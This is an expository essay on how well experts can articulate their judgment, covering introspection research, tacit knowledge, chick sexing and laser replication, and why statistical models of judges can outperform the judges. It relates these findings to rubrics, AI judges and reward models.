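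This accounts for much of the applicant experiment. A woman who read about the spilled coffee couldn't remember how much more she would have liked the applicant without it, because she had never made that comparison. Similarly, a physician asked how much age matters in general may have no memory to consult, but may be able to say what came to mind about the last patient.

One card-sorting experiment seemed to contradict Ericsson and Simon. People sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people got about 72% of the cards right but stated a suitable rule only 48% of the time, which suggested they knew more than they could say. But people who don't know the rule will still pick the right pile about half the time. If they know the answer for a share *k* of the cards, they will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them right, which comes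 to 72% when *k* is 44%, so lucky guesses explain the gap. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon accept that such reports leave things out. People can recognize something without being aware of any intermediate steps, and practice makes other steps automatic. In one memory experiment, most people said they had learned pairs of items by using an item from an earlier list as a link. Significantly fewer said so in a group that practiced for ten more trials after learning the pairs. Experts have practiced for years, so their reports probably omit much of what they do most easily. They also tend to stop talking during the hard parts of a task, which interviewers most want to hear about.

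Pressing people to explain their judgments can lead them to give wrong explanations. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, a boy had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. An interviewer who insists on a rule for every decision may collect many wrong rules in the same way.

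Later experiments supported some of this caution. They found substantial forgetting or fabrication in the reports that people gave after finishing a task.

### Stated weights and actual weights

Many artifacts, including most rubrics, are lists of factors with a weight for each. Researchers can check an expert's stated weights by collecting the expert's judgments on many cases and fitting a formula that predicts those judgments. Suppose the emergency physician says breathing rate and age matter equally, but the formula that best predicts the physician's decisions gives breathing rate three times the weight of age. A score built from the stated weights will then rank some patients differently than the physician would.

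In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind, most of which used clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. They concluded that every study that allowed a comparison "found serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". Nisbett and Wilson, who quote this conclusion, were more impressed that almost all the studies found at least some agreement. They suspected that the experts were again recalling their training, and suggested asking stockbrokers what weights a colleague used. If the answers predicted a stockbroker's own decisions as well as the stockbroker's self-report did, the self-report would show no special insight.

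The best recent evidence is more favorable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. For homes, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

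Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, were worse than the participant at working out the weights. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. This is hard to explain if participants were only applying common beliefs or inferring the weights from their own choices.

The method may partly explain the difference from the older results. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did, while the rest took shortcuts such as considering a single attribute. Excluding the people who used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants had more trouble describing their shortcuts, and only 35–47% got the whole combination right, compared with about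 17% by chance.

This was close to an ideal setting for self-report, though. The researchers had told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and all nine attributes were on the screen. The participants were also expressing their own preferences, which required no expertise. A physician has to pick out the relevant facts before weighing them, and some of those facts may not have been recorded.

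People may also know their weights without being able to state them when asked. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, provide evidence that people can recognize their own weighting policy. This suggests that it could be easier to fit formulas to several experts' decisions and ask each expert to pick the formula that looks right.

Results from physicians are less encouraging. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those researchers had derived statistically from their prescriptions.

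In a second experiment, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors looked at before deciding whether to prescribe. It was similar to the information the doctors said had influenced them, but not to the information that best accounted for their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors may know what they pay attention to but not how much it affects them, which fits Ericsson and Simon's theory. If that is right, doctors can be trusted to say which fields a triage score should contain, but their decisions are a better source for the weights.

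### What experts leave out

A reviewer can question a weight that looks wrong, but a missing step is harder to notice. Richard Clark and colleagues compared what surgeons said while teaching or describing a procedure with a fuller list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with several surgeons. Individual surgeons left out a large share of the actions and decisions on the list. Prompting them and combining their accounts recovered some of what was missing.

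Asking more experts helps less if they all forget the same things. If three surgeons each independently leave out half the steps, all three will miss only one step in eight. But if they leave out a step because every experienced surgeon does it automatically, a fourth surgeon will probably leave it out too. The comparison can't reveal such steps, because the full list also came from surgeons, so it probably underestimates how much surgeons leave out.

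Some practitioners thought researchers were exaggerating the difficulty. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff describes 18 general practitioners who spent a weekend in the 1980s writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. By the end, they concluded that they could agree on draft rules once they concentrated on explicit ones. D'Agapeyeff took this as a sign that elicitation need not be a serious problem if the experts are motivated.

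But D'Agapeyeff says the drafts were far from complete, and doesn't report any test of whether they gave correct diagnoses. Agreement is weak evidence, since 18 doctors with similar training could agree on a rule that none of them follows. D'Agapeyeff's company sold software for building such systems, so it had a commercial interest in the answer.

The company's experience with some 2,000 sets of rules is more informative. D'Agapeyeff found that experts seldom volunteer the shortcuts and checks they use, and that willpower or simple questions don't bring them out. Running a draft program on many combinations of facts until it makes a mistake does. The expert may then state, without apparent thought, a rule about factors the interviewer has never heard of. Ripple-down rules depend on the same effect.

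Some of the rules the experts gave were not in any manual. One draft system for a bank dealt with a law that required fewer formalities when a dead customer's estate was worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would have applied that limit exactly, but according to D'Agapeyeff an expert might well treat an estate of £5,200 as if it were under the limit. This is a small piece of evidence that experts can do more than recite their training. Even so, D'Agapeyeff thought that all the knowledge the company had collected fell short of a single expert's in both quality and quantity.

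### Reasoning as training data

Developers of language models now want experts' reasoning as well as their answers, and some have returned to the two-person interview to get it. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, tried to teach a small language model to judge fiction. They first had annotators score each decision in a story on six main dimensions, each with two or three subdivisions. This failed because annotators could feel that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't assign the fault to any one dimension.

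They then recorded conversations between an expert and a questioner, who asked about any step the expert skipped. The questioner also decided when to stop, because experts tend to stop at whatever seems obvious to them. The questioner should stop when more questions would only produce invented reasons, like the boy's account of the wheel of fortune. An hour of conversation gives 10–20 examples, so the roughly 100 they used would take 5–10 hours.

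After training on these examples, the model distinguished better from worse choices more strongly on 20 pairs of literary options, and showed no significant change on 20 factual pairs. But the evidence that it learned the experts' judgment is weak. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven points during training and chose the one with the strongest result on those same literary pairs (*p* = 0.041). Training also lowered the probabilities the model gave to the real continuations of published stories. And they mainly compared the trained model with the same model before training, which can't show whether the reasoning taught it anything that the experts' choices alone would not have.

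Zou and Xu point out that anything an expert writes will lose information, so it is better to choose what to lose than to find out later. They compare this to JPEG image compression, which saves space by discarding detail that people hardly see. They leave out personal tastes, such as a dislike of stories told in the second person, and working habits, such as writing the ending first. They also leave out purely sensory judgments, such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because, they argue, nobody can turn them into reusable reasoning.

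Tastes and habits seem safe to drop if the aim is to teach judgments that other experts would share. Sensory judgments don't seem safe to drop, because an expert may be right that a sentence doesn't work, or that a patient looks ill, without being able to give a reason. Some philosophers think that such knowledge can't be stated. Even if they are right, a judgment left out of the written reasoning can still go into the training data as a label.

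Zou and Xu also propose a way to decide where an expert's time is worth spending. They would look for decisions on which the model's probabilities differ most from the expert's, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a choice between two options it is

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the probability that the expert gives the first option and *q* is the model's. Suppose the expert is 90% sure of the first option. If the model gives it 88%, the divergence is only 0.003 bits, and an explanation would teach the model very little. At 50% the divergence is 0.53 bits, and at 20% it is 1.65, so those are the decisions to ask about. But nobody can calculate this without knowing *p*, which means collecting the expert's direct judgments before deciding which explanations to ask for.

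## Is some expert knowledge impossible to write down?

People often call knowledge "tacit" when an expert uses it without having put it into words. For example, a physician has tacit knowledge if they can see that a patient is ill but can't say how they can tell. The label doesn't explain why the expert hasn't put the knowledge into words, and there are at least four possible reasons.

| Claim | Example from the emergency department | What might help |
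|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written it down | The author of the ten-line rule forgot about pallor | Show the author cases that the rule gets wrong |
| This expert can't write it down | The physician recognizes "a bad color" but can't describe it | Have someone else study the physician's decisions |
| Nobody can write it at a usable length | The right answer depends on a vast number of combinations of findings | Train on many labeled cases |
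| Nobody can write it at all | No text of any length would be enough | Keep asking experts for direct judgments |

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and they are easy to confuse. If an expert can't answer an interviewer's questions, that shows only that this expert can't write the knowledge down. Several philosophers have argued for stronger claims.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to treat skill as knowledge of facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which advice fits the position or how to follow it.

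Ryle's main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first and then acting on it.
2. Consulting a rule is also something that people do well or badly. They can pick the wrong one, or misapply the right one.
3. So to consult the rule intelligently, a person must first consult a second rule about how to use it.
4. The second rule calls for a third, and so on forever.

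If intelligence worked this way, nobody could ever begin to act. People do act intelligently, so at some point they must be able to apply a rule without consulting another rule.

Ryle borrows a second example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still can't see it. More statements won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference.

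A computer can apply the triage rule's "oxygen saturation < 92%" without any further rule, because its circuits compare two numbers. But line 6 depends on whether the patient has chest pain, and someone has to decide whether tightness that the patient attributes to indigestion counts. The physician could add a definition of chest pain, but then someone would have to apply the words in the definition. In the emergency department, the regress stops with the nurse who fills in the field. When an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, the regress stops with the judge, which learned to recognize a "clear explanation" from its training, not from the rubric.

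So Ryle gives a good reason to think that having a text is never enough to know how to apply it. But he didn't believe the separate claim that some of what experts know can't be written down. He thought it was "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that Ryle had attacked. They argued that someone who knows how to swim knows a fact about some way of swimming, namely that it is a way to swim. They also rejected the first step of the regress, because people can act on what they know without deliberately considering it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a driver who brakes at a red light.

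Ryle's defenders have since revived the regress argument without assuming that people deliberately choose a maxim. People can still apply the right or wrong maxim to a situation, and applying the right one seems to take some skill of its own.

Another objection is that a person can know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. Suppose a non-swimmer watches someone swim, and an instructor truthfully tells her, "That is a way you could swim too." She now knows that this is a way for her to swim, but she still can't swim. The usual reply is that a swimmer knows the same fact in a different way, under what philosophers call a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this idea obscure, and some suspect that it is only know-how under another name.

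Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can perform. On this account, a person who grasps a task practically breaks it into steps they can already carry out.

The dispute matters less for AI training than it might seem. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the fact that a skill is a case of knowing how doesn't show that it is impossible to write down. But their view doesn't imply that a written description would teach the skill, and the swimming example suggests that it often wouldn't. Pavese's comparison is more useful here because it accounts for the reader as well as the text. "Fold in the egg whites" is a complete instruction for a cook, but not for someone who has never folded anything into a batter.

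### Cues that experts don't notice

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, proposed a reason why experts find it hard to describe what they do. He distinguished what people attend to from what they only rely on while attending to something else. Someone reading a sentence relies on the letters but attends to the meaning. His *Logic of Tacit Inference* describes tacit knowing as always working in this direction, from the parts to the whole.

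People can say what they attend to, but Polanyi thought they may be unsure or unaware of what they only rely on. A physician who recognizes that a patient is seriously ill may be relying on skin color, posture and breathing rhythm without attending to any of them separately. Turning their attention to what they rely on doesn't necessarily help people describe it, because a part loses its meaning when they look at it in isolation, as when a reader stares at a single letter and stops reading.

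This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report only what has their attention, and it is a good reason to expect that some experts can't write down what they know. Someone else may still be able to. A researcher could show the physician photographs of patients with the face covered or the color altered, and see when the verdict changes. The researcher would then be attending to the cues that the physician relies on without noticing, and could write them down.

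Polanyi also argued that definitions of things in the world ultimately depend on pointing to examples, and that the learner must work out what the examples have in common. If that is right, even a carefully written rule needs examples. But a labeled dataset consists of examples, so his argument is an objection to training on rules alone, not to training an AI on experts' knowledge.

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further and claimed that experts stop relying on rules. Their model of learning has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus compares novices to a computer following a program. A teacher picks out features of the task that novices can recognize without skill and gives them rules for responding to those features. For example, a learner driver might change gear at a set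 speed, while an experienced driver does so without thinking of a particular speed.

Rousse and Dreyfus, in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, explain that people in the first three stages follow rules and choose plans deliberately because situations don't yet feel familiar. They complain that much of the research stops at these stages, which makes skill look more rational than it is. According to the Dreyfus brothers, experts see at once what a situation calls for and deliberate mainly to improve on that intuition when they have time. The brothers concluded that rule-based expert systems could not capture expertise, and applied this conclusion to medicine in particular.

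They may well be right about how expertise feels, but a rule can reproduce a decision even if the person who made it wasn't following a rule. MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis were about as acceptable as those of Stanford's specialists, who surely didn't combine certainty factors in their heads. Some cases that rules can't handle call for explicit reasoning rather than intuition, as the wind-borne *Coccidioides* infections in the Bay Area did.

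### Building a laser from published instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laser building, where success was easy to recognize because a laser either works or it doesn't. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

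The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Scientists twice tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

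Two examples show what was wrong with the information. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then considered insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory spotted this from experience. In the other example, a laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossibly difficult. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminum banister rail as electrodes.

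Scientists also kept some knowledge secret because their laboratories were competing. Some would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles included enough to prove the achievement but never enough for others to repeat it. Collins accepted that someone might yet build the laser from published sources. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it, though it had begun by telephoning the authors.

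The study is therefore strong evidence that the articles left out essential knowledge, but much weaker evidence that this knowledge couldn't be written down. Once somebody has noticed that the inductance matters, they can say so in a sentence. The builders didn't know which of the laser's many details mattered. An expert who writes a rubric may have the same problem, and may also insist on precision where a rough approximation would do.

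Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unstated. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, because they are keeping a secret, misjudge what the other person needs, or haven't realized that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but no cyclist can work through them fast enough to stay upright. A machine with motors and sensors might be fast enough.

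*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, takes a sense of what local drivers expect and will tolerate. In a review of Collins's book on the subject, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society as a whole, with individuals feeding on it like parasites. In Taber's summary, collective knowledge also includes the craft knowledge that laboratories struggle to pass on. The inductance and the electrodes fit the relational kind better, since people could describe both once they understood them.

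Of the three kinds, collective knowledge is the most likely to be impossible to write down. In his laser paper, Collins tries to list the rules for using the letter *x* in algebra. The letter means the same in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week. But a capital *X* may mean something different, and *x* may stand for another number in the next equation. As the list grows, it comes to resemble a record of every past use of *x*, and even that record wouldn't settle how to use *x* next time.

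Collins thought this kind of knowledge explained why people could act on their understanding of a social situation and machines couldn't. Language models now do much of this, including using *x* correctly, though nobody gave them the list. They learned from an enormous number of examples that members of society had written. So Collins may have been right that the rules are impossible to list but wrong that this keeps machines out. Recent evidence also suggests that written criteria work less well for collective judgments. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found that a model trained on people's judgments predicts preferences better than written criteria do, and that its advantage tends to grow with the number of people judging. They don't claim that the difference is tacit knowledge.

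### What a program's author understands

The computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that code leaves out some of what its programmers know, even though it must be complete enough for a machine to run. He says the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls their "theory" of the program, and that the text is secondary. Following Ryle, he uses "theory" to mean the knowledge that lets someone do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

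Naur says this understanding goes beyond the code and its documentation in three ways. All three apply to line 2 of the triage rule, "if oxygen saturation < 92%: urgent".

- The author knows how the program relates to the world. The number comes from a clip on the patient's finger, which can give a misleading reading if the hand is cold.
- The author knows why each part is as it is, such as why the limit is 92% and not 90%.
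- The author knows how to change the program when circumstances change. If the hospital opens a clinic for chronic lung disease, many patients will have low readings on an ordinary day, and the line will need an exception.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code and extensive notes on the design, and could ask for advice. In several major cases, it proposed additions that would have ruined the design, even though the compiler already had facilities for the purpose. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later worked on the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

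Naur concludes from this that recovering a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but the story doesn't support so strong a claim. The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so somebody had written down the relevant knowledge. Like Ryle's weak chess player, the second group had the advice but didn't see when to use it. Naur himself adds that an attempt at recovery would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original, which suggests that a new team could end up with some workable understanding. He also relies on a couple of cases he had seen or heard about, without any controlled comparison.

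The authors' help is more revealing, because they could say what was wrong with each proposal as soon as they saw it but couldn't have answered every possible proposal in advance. Experts who add ripple-down rules are in the same position. This supports the claim about usable length better than the claim that the knowledge can't be put into words.

A system that learns from a program's outputs doesn't need the theory held by the program's author, as long as the cases are the kind the author had in mind. But if the lung clinic opens and nobody changes line 2, the rule will mark hundreds of stable patients as urgent, and the system will learn to do the same.

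### One minute of instruction

Chick sexing has long been a favorite example of a skill that can't be put into words. Egg producers want to separate males from females soon after hatching, when the only visible difference is a tiny bump inside the chick's rear opening. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy and look at each one for about half a second. In many cases, the sexers say they have no idea how they decide, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002). The psychologist Irving Biederman looked at published photographs on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference.

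For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph of a chick. When they compared the circled bumps, they found that the male ones bulged outward and the female ones were flat or hollow. They sketched the shapes, and Carlson agreed that these distinguished the sexes.

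The researchers then wrote a page of instructions that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A round, full swelling like a ball meant a male, and a pointed or flat one meant a female. The researchers tested 36 students and faculty members on 18 photographs, half of males and half of females, and gave about half of the participants the instructions before a second attempt. Five professionals judged the same photographs.

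| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected score if each type were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who tried again without the instructions fell from 59% to 54%, so the improvement didn't come from practice. The instructed novices also started making the professionals' mistakes. Across the photographs, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

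The novices had not become better than the professionals, who were at a disadvantage in this test. The photographs came from a study of rare and difficult types, and the professionals could not press on the bump and watch its shape change, as they can with a live chick. All five professionals misjudged one female whose bump looked rounded only because of the camera angle. The researchers also derived their rule from the same 18 photographs used in the test, so the rule might work less well on new ones.

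The rule would not be enough for the job, either. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. At 89.8% accuracy, a sexer would have owed the hatchery about $27 for every thousand chicks. The professionals said they had reached 95% within a few months, but that learning all the rare types took years. One said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over 1,000. The instructions also didn't teach anyone to hold a chick and expose the bump without hurting the chick.

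Even so, a minute's reading taught people a large part of a visual skill that many had thought could not be put into words. Carlson knew where to look, but two outsiders worked out what he was seeing there. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

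### What no text can hold

The laser and chick examples are good evidence for the weaker claims that experts leave out a great deal they could write down, and that other people can sometimes state what a particular expert can't. When an expert says a skill is impossible to explain, it is worth having someone else study the expert's decisions before giving up.

There is also a mathematical reason to think some knowledge is too long to write down. Suppose the right triage decision depends on 30 yes-or-no findings, which can occur in 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Ten lines may be enough to describe the urgent combinations if they follow a simple pattern. If they follow no pattern, the only complete rule is a table with a billion rows, and a physician who filled in one row a second without stopping would need 34 years. Many skills probably fall in between, like chick sexing, where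 a short rule covers most birds and the rest require a long list of types.

The same example counts against the claim that some expert judgments can't be written down. Any consistent set of decisions about a limited number of recorded findings will fit into a table of some size. But the table can't include anything the record leaves out, such as pallor. Someone also has to fill in the table's fields, which is Ryle's point, and the table can't contain decisions a profession hasn't made yet, such as when to use a drug that nobody has invented. These problems limit what experts can write, but they don't prevent a machine from reproducing the decisions experts already make.

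A neural network can hold knowledge that nobody has stated. The models that Spangher and colleagues trained on people's preferences each contain about 8 billion numbers. Those numbers are all stored in a file, but nobody could read them and learn why one story is better than another. The network may have learned something that the judges knew but never said, or it may have learned a shortcut, like the system that treated the mere presence of an oxygen reading as a sign of urgency. Its answers on familiar cases could look the same either way.

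## Why can a simple model of an expert beat the expert?

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that a formula with about a dozen numbers often predicts as accurately as an experienced professional with the same information, and sometimes more accurately. This is the best evidence that something much simpler than an expert can stand in for one.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared two ways of making the same forecast. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the facts of a case and decides. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts, using weights calculated from earlier cases with known outcomes. For example, either method could use test scores, college grades and ratings of recommendation letters to predict how well a graduate student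 will do.

The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in every study but one, and a later critic traced that exception to a statistical error. In several studies the professionals did no better even though they had information the formulas lacked.

Many more comparisons followed, and after 25 years of them, Dawes could find no study in which professionals had beaten a formula that used the same coded facts (*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*). A later review of 136 medical and psychological studies, summarized by Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that the formulas were usually at least as accurate as the professionals, but the professionals were sometimes more accurate.

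All these formulas got their weights from outcomes. AI developers often pay for expert judgment because they have no outcomes to learn from, or would have to wait years for them.

### A formula that imitates one judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without using any outcomes. One example in the paper is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. The psychologist has learned something from experience, but also gets tired, bored and distracted. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the expert's past decisions and using it in the expert's place. Researchers call this method "bootstrapping", and the formula is a model of the expert, or "judge".

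Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Using only these scores, 29 clinical psychologists had rated every patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He used the diagnoses only to check the results.

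| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gains were small, and in one of the seven groups of patients the typical psychologist beat the typical model by 0.07. Still, the results went against psychologists' general belief that the MMPI had to be read as a pattern and not by adding up separate scores.

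The models did better because they were consistent. If a psychologist rates the same set of scores 7 on Monday and 5 on Friday, at least one of the ratings is wrong. A formula gives the same answer both days. Fitting it to hundreds of ratings averages out much of the psychologist's random error and keeps the general tendency. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists had already removed most of the random error, and a model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself, which supports this explanation.

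A model of the judge can't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. If a psychologist always gives one score too much weight, a formula that models their judgments will too. Averaging many judges also doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

The reward model in RLHF is also a model of the judge, so it may be more consistent than the people whose choices it learned from. But Goldberg's formulas had only 11 weights, too few to fit all the random errors in hundreds of ratings. In one test, Goldberg fitted the weights to just 33 patients, and the models' share of wins fell to 62%. A neural network with billions of weights could copy far more of the judges' random errors unless its developers prevent this.

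### Equal weights do even better

Dawes had found a similar result in 1971 among graduate students in the University of Oregon's psychology department. Faculty members rated 111 of them on a five-point scale after they had been admitted. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, compared with 0.25 for a model of the committee. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

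The committee's correlation of 0.19 is not very reliable. It rests on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The committee had also turned down the applicants it liked least, which narrowed the range of ratings, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan tested whether the judges' weights mattered. They took five sets of data, including Goldberg's, and put all the facts on a common scale. They gave each fact a random weight, fixing only its direction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They made 10,000 such formulas for each set and also tried equal weights.

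| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
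| Value of an ellipse, by a formula the experimenters chose | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In every case, the models of the judges beat the judges, and equal weights beat the models. Random weights did about as well, on average, as the weights taken from the judges. Any consistent formula that got the direction of each fact's effect right would have done about as well, so the models' success didn't come from capturing how much each judge thought each fact mattered.

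Weights matter less than people expect because quite different weights often give similar results. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two unrelated facts on the same scale. The formulas 2*X* + *Y* and *X* + 2*Y* give more weight to different facts, but their results correlate at 0.80. If the facts tend to rise and fall together, the correlation is higher.

A sum can also work when the true relationship isn't a sum. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and grayness in pairs and adding the products. Just adding the three features gave a correlation of at least 0.97 with that value, because increasing any one of them always raised the value.

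Equal weights even beat weights fitted to outcomes in three of the five tasks. Fitted weights are unstable when there are few cases. Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per fact to beat equal weights on new cases, so a model with ten facts would need at least 150 cases with known outcomes.

People still have to choose the facts and record them in a useful form. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in picking the right variables, after which people only have to "know how to add". The form can change whether a model beats the expert, as one apparent exception shows. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgment were right 72% of the time. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg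 rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

### The lens model equation

An equation from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik shows when a model of a judge will beat the judge. Brunswik treated both the judgment and the outcome as depending on the same set of cues, or observable facts.

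Suppose the emergency physician rates how urgent 200 patients are, and the hospital later records how ill each one turned out to be. A researcher fits one formula that predicts the outcomes from cues such as age and pulse, and another that predicts the physician's ratings from the same cues. Both formulas are linear, which means that they multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. The physician's accuracy is then

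*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Accuracy: the correlation between the physician's ratings and the outcomes | to be calculated |
| *R*ₑ | Predictability of the outcomes: the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them | 0.7 |
| *R*ₛ | Predictability of the physician: the correlation between the ratings and the formula fitted to them | 0.8 |
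| *G* | Match: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.9 |
| *C* | Unmodeled skill: the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.1 |

The first part of the equation is the accuracy that comes from weighting the cues and adding them up. The second part is the accuracy that comes from anything else. *C* is positive if patients whom the physician rates higher than the physician's own formula predicts also tend to be more ill than the other formula predicts. In that case, the physician may have noticed an informative combination of cues, or something that nobody recorded.

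With the numbers in the table, the first part is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.043. The physician's accuracy is their sum, about 0.55.

The physician's formula is perfectly predictable, so replacing the physician with it raises *R*ₛ to 1. The second part becomes zero, leaving *G* · *R*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula loses all the physician's unmodeled skill but gains more from consistency. The physician would be more accurate only if 0.504 + 0.428 × *C* were greater than 0.63, which requires *C* to be above about 0.29.

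### How much skill lies outside the formula

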